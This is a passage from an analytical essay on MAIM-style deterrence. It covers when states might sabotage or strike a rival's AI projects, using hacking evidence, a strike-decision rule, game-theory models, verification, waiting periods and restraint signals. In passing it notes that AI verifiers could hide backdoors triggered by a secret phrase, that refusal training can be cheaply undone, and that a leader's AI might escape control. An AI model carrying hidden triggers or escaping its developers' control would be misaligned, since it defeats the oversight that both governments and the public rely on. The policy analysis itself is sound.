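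The leader can prepare by spreading out its chips, hiding some, strengthening buildings and keeping spare capacity. Mazarr recommends all of these, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also want an AI industry that could survive attacks. These measures differ greatly in cost. The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States needs at least $2 billion more for physical and cyber defences, but at least $500 billion more for computing capacity. A fully fault-tolerant data centre duplicates everything, including the AI chips, and a company in a race would be reluctant to leave half its chips idle when they could speed up its research.

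Hendrycks and Khoja expect this trade-off to slow a determined leader down, but a leader can spread chips out without leaving them idle. A company that already runs many sites gets some protection as a by-product of growing, and if superintelligence arrives as gradually as Mazarr expects, the company will have time to add more. The paper's defender suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays vulnerable. Without such an agreement, the paper's argument that sabotage is easy looks strongest for a recursion that starts soon and runs at a few giant sites.

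### Hacking a leader with better AI

The lower steps of the escalation ladder depend on hacking, because missiles are a poor way to slow down a rival with limited force. AI could make hacking much easier or much harder, and so far there is evidence for both.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. This mix of skills seems to favour attackers, since they need to exploit flaws and defenders mainly need to find and fix them.

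But the leader will probably be the first country to have such a model. A follower would then be attacking the leader's networks with weaker tools than the defenders had, and the leader could use its own model to attack the follower. An AI that favours attackers in general may therefore make the leader harder to sabotage. The follower's position would also get worse during a recursion, because the gap in hacking ability would presumably widen along with the gaps in other abilities.

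Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) supports the defence more directly. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program can't misbehave in some specified way, with a computer checking each step. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws, which no amount of searching for them can do. Proofs used to be so slow to write that experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Working with its partner Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them.

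The proofs still cover much less than a saboteur could attack. One result shows that certain simple test programs can't crash with a memory error, as long as their input stays below a set size. A data centre runs far more software than that, and a proof about a program doesn't protect against an employee who helps a foreign government or a component that someone altered before delivery. A leader might secure its own code and still lose electricity because its supplier hadn't secured theirs.

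Saboteurs can also get in before the defences improve. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. According to the American Security Project, they wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a conflict over Taiwan. They spent ten months inside the network of one small Massachusetts utility. This suggests China could prepare cyberattacks on AI projects well in advance, though a leader with much better AI might find such intruders as soon as it looked seriously for them.

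For now, attackers probably have the advantage, since almost all software is unverified and AI companies have struggled to keep even startups out. That could change in the months when a follower most needs its cyberattacks to work. If the leader spent the first weeks of a recursion securing its networks, a follower that had waited for firm evidence might find most routes into them closed.

The follower would then face the situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear in *Against racing to AGI*, with missiles as its only remaining threat. A missile strike might put a data centre out of use for longer than a cyberattack would, as Amazon's experience in Bahrain suggests, but the follower could not disguise it as a software fault. Ukraine and Russia were already at war when they began bombing each other's data centres, whereas a follower that did this in peacetime would risk starting a war.

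## Whether to strike, wait or race under uncertainty

A government might accept the risk of starting a war if it expected to be far weaker later. Theorists have long found such preventive wars puzzling because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some settlement should leave both better off.

### Why a declining state may fight

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why a declining state might go to war with a rising one. The rising state can promise to be generous in future, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts a lot in a short time.

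Suppose two states share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining benefits, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 50 to it (60% of 100, minus 10) and 30 to the rising state. Both would prefer splitting the benefits 55 to 45 to fighting.

Now suppose the rising state's chance of winning will go up from 40% to 80% within a year. It could then expect 62 from a war over the remaining 90, so it would accept no less in a settlement. Even if it gave the declining state everything in the first year, the declining state would end up with at most 38, so the declining state does better by fighting immediately for 50. If the rising state's chance went up by only five points a year, it could expect just 30.5 from a war next year. That would leave up to 69.5 for the declining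 state, which would have no need to fight.

An intelligence recursion could shift power much faster than ordinary economic growth does. In the earlier lead model, a tenfold speedup widened a six-month gap to five years within half a year. The two sides would have little time to negotiate, and the leader might have nothing to offer that would make up for what its rival stood to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, for example, would not be reassured if the United States promised to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A copy of the leader's best model would be worth more than a promise, because the leader couldn't take it back. But after a month of tenfold recursion, that copy would be ten months of ordinary progress behind.

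Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power as much as this theory requires. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. A country that had lost the AI race could still bid this way, so the leader's chance of getting what it wanted might never come near the 80% in the example.

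### When a strike is worth the risk

A government that has received a warning could apply a simple rule. It should strike if

P × S × L > K

where P is the chance that the threat is real, S is the chance that the strike works, L is the loss that a successful strike would avert, and K is the cost of striking. In the earlier example of false alarms, one sign raised the chance of a real recursion to about 30%. If a strike has a 50% chance of working, P × S is 15%, and the loss has to be about 6.7 times the cost to justify an attack.

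The main reason not to launch a missile attack on a nuclear power is the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a government thinks nuclear war would be twice as bad as the domination it fears. At the odds above, it shouldn't attack if the attack has more than a 7.5% chance of leading to nuclear war, even if it ignores every other drawback. Covert sabotage would do the attacker far less harm. If domination would be 100 times as bad as that harm, sabotage is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1% chance of averting domination. The rule therefore justifies frequent minor sabotage much more readily than missile strikes. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller makes the related point that a high chance of failure won't deter a rival who loses almost nothing by trying.

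The rule gives extreme results if L has no limit. Fearon notes that if people are free to attribute to AI any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. A government that treated every possible recursion as a threat to its existence would be close to this position and could justify an attack on very weak evidence. Its main restraint would be that nuclear war also threatens its existence.

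### Waiting for better evidence

Waiting can raise or lower P. Suppose the government that has seen one sign waits a month for a second, equally reliable and independent of the first. P rises to 77% if the second sign appears and falls to about 9% if it doesn't. The table shows the recommended action under the rule if a strike still has a 50% chance of working.

| Loss averted, as a multiple of the cost of striking | After one sign | If the second sign appears | If the second sign doesn't appear |
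|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Don't strike | Don't strike | Don't strike |
| 5 | Don't strike | Strike | Don't strike |
| 10 | Strike | Strike | Don't strike |
| 30 | Strike | Strike | Strike |

A government in the bottom row has no reason to wait, because it would attack no matter what it learned. The same is true of any government that puts the loss at more than about 23 times the cost. So the governments most afraid of a rival's superintelligence would have the least reason to check whether the danger was real.

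In the third row, the government should strike after one sign if it has to decide at once, but it may do better by waiting. Striking immediately produces an average net gain of 0.5 times the cost of striking. Waiting raises the average to 0.89 times that cost if the chance of success stays at 50%, mainly because the government avoids many pointless attacks. Waiting remains better until the delay cuts the chance of success to about 34%. A month's delay might cut it that far if the leader spent the time copying its models to hidden sites and securing its networks.

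### Hiding, understating and sprinting

The leader can guess how its rival is reasoning and try to make an attack look less worthwhile. Hiding its progress keeps the rival's estimate of P low. The leader could also spread false information, and Arnold, in his essay for AI Frontiers, thinks advanced AI could make such propaganda especially effective. But if the rival discovered the deception, it would probably trust the leader's next reassurance even less.

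Concealment can also make an attack more likely even if nobody discovers what is hidden. In the calculation above, a real recursion produced the second sign 80% of the time, so its absence was reassuring. Suppose the rival knows that the leader is good at hiding and expects the sign in only 40% of real cases. If the sign doesn't appear, P falls only from 30% to 22%. A government that considers the potential loss ten times as bad as striking would then attack, but it would have held back if the leader were more open.

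Openness therefore helps to protect a country whose project is harmless. If most such countries were open, any country that kept its project secret would look guilty, but a country can also keep a harmless project secret because it fears theft.

The leader could instead try to finish before anyone can stop it. In the earlier illustration, a rival needed 12 weeks to respond to a warning. A leader that thought it could secure its project in eight weeks would gain from starting quickly, even if the recursion was obvious from the first day. Rushing would presumably mean less testing, which would give rivals another reason to be afraid.

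A rival's official assurances might not help a government much. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which teams play the governments and companies in an AI race. According to its developers, the players running companies tended to emphasise safety when talking to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. If real companies behave like this, a government could sincerely but wrongly assure its rival that a project was cautious.

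### Fear on both sides

The leader may also consider attacking first, to destroy a rival's means of attack before the rival uses or even develops them. Mueller lists this among the ways to protect an AI programme, but warns that it could set off a major war between the United States and China.

Arnold describes how fear could push both sides to attack first. Each side reasons that it will be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it had better attack first. Each also knows that the other is reasoning the same way, which makes waiting seem even more dangerous. He calls this situation "deeply unstable".

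This spiral is weaker than the nuclear version in one respect. A nuclear first strike might destroy the missiles that threaten the attacker, but destroying a rival's data centres leaves its missiles and hackers in place, so the rival can still retaliate against the attacker's data centres. If both sides lose their data centres, the leader loses the more valuable project. For the follower, as Mueller puts it, this may be like giving up a rook to take a queen. A leader's threat to retaliate in kind may therefore do little to deter the follower, and a threat of something worse is harder to believe.

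The chess comparison draws on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary that responded to the MAIM proposal within the month and warned of a hair-trigger balance. Mazarr has since added that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it relies on striking first instead of on retaliation.

A recent false alarm shows how quickly a military can begin to act on bad information. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle's title may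 overstate how close this came to war, because stopping a ship is much less provocative than bombing a data centre in China. But officials can inspect a ship's cargo, whereas they would have no comparable way to check a report that a Chinese company had automated its research.

Two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, disagree about whether moving faster would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer because governments would agree sooner on what AI can do. Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem, since it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. In terms of the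 strike rule, a faster race shortens the time governments spend guessing but also gives them less time to check their guesses. Kreps's case depends heavily on transparency, and the leader in a close race has little reason to be transparent.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for both these dangers and poor visibility. They think that without cooperation, rational states could not avoid escalating. MAIM's escalation ladders are supposed to replace this "unstructured preemption" with steps that both sides recognise.

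The strike rule partly supports mild steps. A mild step has a low K, so a government can respond to weak evidence without risking everything, then learn from the leader's reaction. But a short response window may leave no time for mild steps. MAIM also encourages states to prepare sabotage in advance, which lets them respond quickly but also makes hasty mistakes easier.

### Games of racing and sabotage

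Several researchers have used game theory to work out when states would hold back. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that each choose a normal pace of development or a faster, riskier one, without knowing what the other will choose. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first is x, which is less than half. Otherwise each has an even chance. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI or a conflict between great powers.

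A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, at a cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, and neither wants to accelerate as long as it expects the other to hold back.

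For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the gain from accelerating alone is 20. A shared cost of 10 then produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 30 produces a coordination game.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
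| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

Even when c is 30, both countries may end up accelerating. A country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by joining in and only 10 by holding back, because it bears the shared loss either way. This is true however large c is. It assumes, though, that a second reckless project adds no further danger. If it did, a country would have more reason to hold back.

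Abraham and colleagues also let the countries play repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. Caution can then last if it brings better returns along the way. When each country sticks to one strategy, the extra return from caution in each round must exceed (1 − p)/p times the net gain from accelerating alone, where p is the chance that nobody reaches AGI in that round. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 10, the net gain is 10, so the extra return must exceed about 1.1 per round when the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and 40 when it is 80%.

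The countries could make cooperation easier to sustain by agreeing that if one ever accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. This threat works if AGI is probably still many rounds away and mutual caution leaves both countries better off than mutual acceleration. But caution may not leave them better off in the meantime, since companies with better models usually attract more customers and investment. The threat also deters less if the next round may be the last.

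In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman were more hopeful about cooperation. They argued that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and governments know this, a race greatly increases the risks of war between great powers and of losing control. They called the result a trust dilemma, in which each side would cooperate if it were confident that the other would. This closely resembles Abraham and colleagues' coordination game.

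Abraham and colleagues' conclusion requires both governments to take the shared dangers seriously, because one that worries too little is enough to start the race. They assume that the two countries agree about the size of c, but real governments may not. If one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will accelerate whatever happens, and the second, knowing this, will accelerate too.

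In these games, a country can't attack its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage. In its basic game, the United States and China would achieve the highest growth by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes each makes the competition less stable. Cooperation may become possible when the game includes growing risks such as misuse and misalignment.

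MAIM's advocates want a threat of sabotage that states seldom have to carry out, but in Root's basic game both sides carry it out and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. His finding on repeated play also contrasts with that of Abraham and colleagues, who think repeated play can help countries cooperate. The results evidently depend heavily on which moves a model allows and what payoffs it assumes, so neither is a forecast.

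Instead of waiting or resorting to sabotage, a follower can take more risks to try to win. The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology safely. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile follower that is fairly close uses the technology before it is safe, because it sees no other way to win. The paper compares such a state to a runner just behind the leaders, who is more tempted to cut a corner than a runner who is level with them or far behind.

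If the follower in this dangerous position catches up, the shared risk falls. Theft or distillation that closed the gap could therefore make a bitter rivalry safer, though it would make a milder one more dangerous. China's lag of about three months may put it in the position that Stafford and colleagues worry about, depending on how hostile one considers the rivalry. Sabotage would have a similar benefit only if it slowed the leader enough for the follower to stop taking risks.

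### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the problem without a formal game. Their framework has four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well preventive action would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The first three correspond roughly to L, S and K in the strike rule. The last also affects L, because a government has less to fear from a stronger country if it never expects to fight it.

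An analysis of three scenarios concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Its framework suggests this is because a state must both expect a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival and believe that force can prevent its decline without unacceptable harm to itself. A government could easily believe the first and doubt the second, especially if the rival had nuclear weapons and could rebuild. War is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they think the change will be rapid and the first country's lead will last.

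They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This fits the strike rule, because a country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it in the attack. A follower has to act on a forecast, with weaker tools. The finding reverses the roles in MAIM, where the leader is supposed to fear sabotage by the follower. The follower also has another reason to act early, since the leader might attack once it has AGI.

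In the game that Axios describes, teams playing governments that thought they were falling behind occasionally used military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers said that concern about this had been rising. Players risk no lives by starting a war, so they may do it more readily than a real government would. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is also for war, and is compatible with a good deal of covert sabotage. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the low estimate for war but refers to preventive "attacks" when it compares the two motives.

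The newsletter Import AI points out that advisers who convince government leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may make an attack more likely, but saying little would leave those leaders unprepared. MAIM's advocates face the same difficulty, because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to make a credible threat also has the strongest motive to attack if it is falling behind.

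## Proposals to make leads more visible, slower or less dangerous

A government has less reason to attack a rival's AI projects if it can check what they are doing, has time to react, or could live with being behind for a while. People who disagree about MAIM have proposed ways to achieve each of these, and some of their proposals would undermine others.

### Inspections that protect secrets

Human inspectors in a rival's data centre would learn things its owner wants to keep secret, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI verifier instead. It would examine the code and commands on site and tell the other government only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits.

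Both governments would have to trust the verifier. American engineers would suspect a Chinese one of spying, and Beijing would suspect an American one of always answering yes. The two governments could build it together and each keep a copy to test, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a model has no hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase.

A positive result would also cover only the building the verifier was in. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about could not or would not help to attack it, and that the leader has no secret ones. In February 2026 they called the technology for checking known systems "relatively nascent". To rule out secret systems, a rival might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. They also warn that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse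 certain requests, so a single inspection would be weak evidence of how the model would behave a month later. Chips with built-in limits on what they will run might help, but could take several more years to develop.

Hendrycks and Khoja were more optimistic in September 2025, when they described research on verification as early but promising. They expect the threat of sabotage to lead states to adopt verification, but if a recursion could begin in 2027, states might face that threat well before the technology is ready.

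The closest thing to an AI inspector in late 2026 is an outside evaluator with staff-level access. Anthropic has given six METR employees roughly the access its own staff have (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, encourages similar steps. But even after seeing the redacted evidence, METR's researchers remained quite uncertain about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A Chinese inspector trying to answer the same question would presumably see much less.

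In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, and both are so deeply embedded in armies and economies that an inspector who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn a great deal about the rest of those armies and economies. States accepted nuclear inspectors partly because inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft. An inspector checking a leading AI model might need its algorithms, training data and details of how the owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

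Part of this argument doesn't apply to the inspections MAIM needs. An inspector looking for an intelligence recursion has to find out whether people or AIs are running the research, which matters even at a company with no military customers. But the point about secrets applies fully, because the records that would show who is running the research are among the company's most valuable. An AI verifier would remove this objection if somebody could build one that both sides trusted.

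Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make their military AI recognisable, for example with cryptographic watermarks, special chips or separate networks, and would supply military AI only to countries that did the same. Vaynman and Volpe compare this with long-range rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos in remote places and the launchers stood above ground, so anybody could tell them apart. Companies might join the cartel to avoid losing government customers. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar reason, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

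A cartel might make autonomous weapons easier to monitor, but it wouldn't show whether a company had automated its research. Vaynman and Volpe also admit that the temptation to cheat would be too strong for a cartel to survive if the first country to reach AGI gained a massive advantage, which is the situation that worries MAIM's advocates.

### Earlier red lines on computing power

The earlier red lines that Abecassis proposed for MIRI, on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, would give rivals more time. A chip factory takes years to build, and even xAI, which built the first stage of its Colossus data centre unusually fast, took 122 days. A rival that needed 12 weeks to respond, as in the illustration above, would have had about five weeks to spare if it had started on the first day of work on Colossus.

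Abecassis's approach would prevent advanced AI altogether, not just one use of it. This would require much more of the threatened country, so he sees promise in adding inducements, such as a credible commitment to share the benefits of AI.

The limit has also become harder to set since he wrote in April 2025. The world now has about 20 million AI chips, and AI already does much of the leading companies' research. If the limit were higher than the computing power these companies already have, they could start a recursion without building anything new. If it were lower, a rival would be demanding that they shut down working data centres. Strategists call this compellence, and they generally consider it harder than deterrence because the other side has to give something up publicly.

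### Amodei's waiting period

The leading country could also slow a recursion through its own laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because progress had sped up so much since the summer. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined possible legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. During that time, the developer could not use the model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

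Amodei wants a principled line between the routine use of AI in research, which companies have done for years, and AI that builds its own successors without human involvement. The rule wouldn't require anyone to decide exactly when such a recursion had begun. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment.

Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff to estimate how much delay the rule would cause: Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

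| Length of the wait | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The two estimates use the same underlying model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

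The wait could still help a rival decide whether to attack. A stronger model would exist for at least 60 days before it could speed up research, and that period might serve as a warning. The 12-week response in the earlier illustration would take longer than 60 days but would just fit within 90. If inspections cut the response to six weeks, it would fit within either wait. But the rival would have to learn when the wait had begun, and Amodei's outline doesn't require companies to tell foreign governments.

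The rule restricts the new model's use in AI research but not in cybersecurity, so the leader could spend the 60 days using it to secure its own networks. A rival that took the whole period to decide whether to attack might then find that its cyberattacks no longer worked.

An American law wouldn't bind China. If Chinese companies were 93 days behind, as Raschka's comparison of open models suggests, and went through the same takeoff without waiting, a 126-day American delay would let them reach superintelligence 33 days before the Americans. A 14-day wait would leave the United States with 56 days of its lead. China's shortage of chips would probably slow its takeoff, so these figures may exaggerate the danger to the United States. A one-sided wait might also calm Beijing, which would have little reason to sabotage a leader it expected to overtake, but Washington would then have a reason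 to attack.

Amodei wants to keep the lead. He opposes a pause, insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and favors talks with China on AI safety alongside continued export controls on chips. Lifland thinks this underestimates the problem. He argues that making superintelligence safe enough would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

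Such a deal would need a way to show that each side had slowed. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. Under the 1987 treaty on those missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side's crews destroy them, but a slowdown in research involves nothing that inspectors could watch as easily.

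Some people also doubt the companies' motives. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's suggestion was a genuine call to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. They call this strategy restraint, and criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for dismissing American assurances without considering whether the United States could deliberately build trust.

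A promise is more convincing if it costs the leader something. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal, according to when the leader bears the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost.

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks the promise | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | Nobody may be able to punish a dominant state |
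| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow rules | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base built to protect an ally | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third party | The deposit may look small beside the gains from domination |

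They use a simple game to show why sunk costs don't reassure a rival. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating its rival. If it pays a nonrefundable 100 in advance, it still gains 100 by dominating rather than holding back, so the payment doesn't change its choice. If it would lose the 100 only by breaking a promise not to dominate, it has nothing to gain from domination. A penalty of that size might therefore reassure the rival, whatever the leader's real intentions. Such a penalty is hard to find when the prize is control of the world.

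AI makes this worse in two ways. The leader may become so powerful that losses that seem enormous today no longer matter to it, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Its intentions may also change, either with a new president or because power changes the people who hold it, which they call the type shift problem.

Their most practical idea for a reducible cost is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The chips would serve as a deposit that the United States never needs to get back, so it couldn't wait for them to be returned and then attack. However, a deposit worth 5% of a country's annual output would be worth only 0.5% if AI made its economy ten times as large. A dominant leader might also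 take the chips back by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival.

A stronger kind of commitment, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, would make the attack itself impossible or extremely difficult. For instance, American AI could lack the ability to design certain weapons, or reliably refuse to. Patell and Guest list serious obstacles to this:

- Developers don't know how to make AI refuse reliably.
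- Rivals would struggle to verify that it did.
- AI that helps with science in general might produce inventions that are useful in war.
- An AI that kept the rule might still help to build a successor without it.

Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Another mechanism would automatically punish the United States if sensors detected an American first strike, perhaps by cutting power to important military data centres. They compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival that could fool the sensors could switch off American data centres at will. Patell and Guest think the United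 States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

Their nearer-term suggestions are more ordinary. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations, the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Some of these steps might backfire, because new rules for AI-designed weapons could suggest that such weapons were coming.

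Patell and Guest concede that these measures probably wouldn't fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. A less certain rival needs less reassurance. In the earlier example, each of three steps had a 50% chance, so the danger was 12.5%. If American restraint cut the chance of the last step, in which the United States uses its advantage against the rival, to 20%, the danger would fall to 5%. Under the strike rule, if a strike had a 50% chance of working, the rival would then attack only if it judged its potential loss to be more than 40 times what it would lose by striking, instead of 16 times. The United States might also need to keep its promise of restraint only until the rival caught up.

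Restraint doesn't address a rival's fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. A rival that believed every American promise could still worry that American engineers couldn't stop their own system.

### Surviving a rival's lead

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also learn as much as it could about foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society much harder to damage. He considers resilience most important, partly because it would preserve the ability to retaliate, which kept the Cold War stable.

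He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His other recommendations are also in some tension, because he wants the best possible intelligence on China's projects but wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its own. If China followed the same advice, each country would learn less about the other's projects despite spying more. That might be tolerable if superintelligence arrives as gradually as he expects, because neither side would have to react quickly to what it saw.

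Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which also draws on the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Countermeasures could make a temporary lead much less frightening. In the earlier example of a submarine-tracking network, a Rideout strategy would make good use of the follower's 18 months to prepare. It would help less against a sudden advance in hacking or intelligence analysis that needed no construction. Neither strategy would stop a reckless project, so a government that mainly feared an escaped AI would still want a way to interfere.

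### The conflict between protection and vulnerability

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI projects into three approaches.

| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Makes the attack likely to fail | The state pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can choose any weak point that remains |
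| Threaten and respond | Makes the attack too costly | Threats against small or deniable attacks are hard to believe |
| Reassure and reward | Makes peace more attractive | Rivals may not believe the assurances, and the leader can withdraw the rewards |

A state can combine these approaches, but Mueller warns that it can't both protect its AI projects as much as possible and reassure rivals as much as possible by leaving those projects vulnerable. MAIM depends on each side being able to sabotage the other's projects, while Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller all want American AI to withstand an attack. If it could, an American government could start a recursion with much less fear of interference. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore warn that some kinds of hardening could look like a drastic escalation.

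Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres far from cities, but Mueller points out that a state could make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. Keeping data centres away from cities makes sabotage less horrific and so perhaps more likely, while putting them near civilians does the opposite.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent for states agreeing to stay vulnerable. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could still destroy the other. Each could watch for the other's radars and launch sites from space, but cybersecurity is much harder to see from outside, and a company has good reasons to improve it that are unrelated to foreign governments. The United States ended the treaty by withdrawing in 2002, partly because it wanted defences against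 other countries. A government could similarly decide to secure its AI because it worries about terrorists or smaller states.

Mueller doubts that the United States could leave itself vulnerable enough to reassure rivals, because its AI industry is large, redundant and mostly privately owned. Rivals would also have to believe they could do enough damage to make the United States behave.

Once in place, protection reduces the reward for attacking. Under the strike rule, if there is a 30% chance that the recursion is real, protection that cuts a strike's chance of success from 50% to 10% raises the loss needed to justify striking from 6.7 to more than 33 times the strike's cost.

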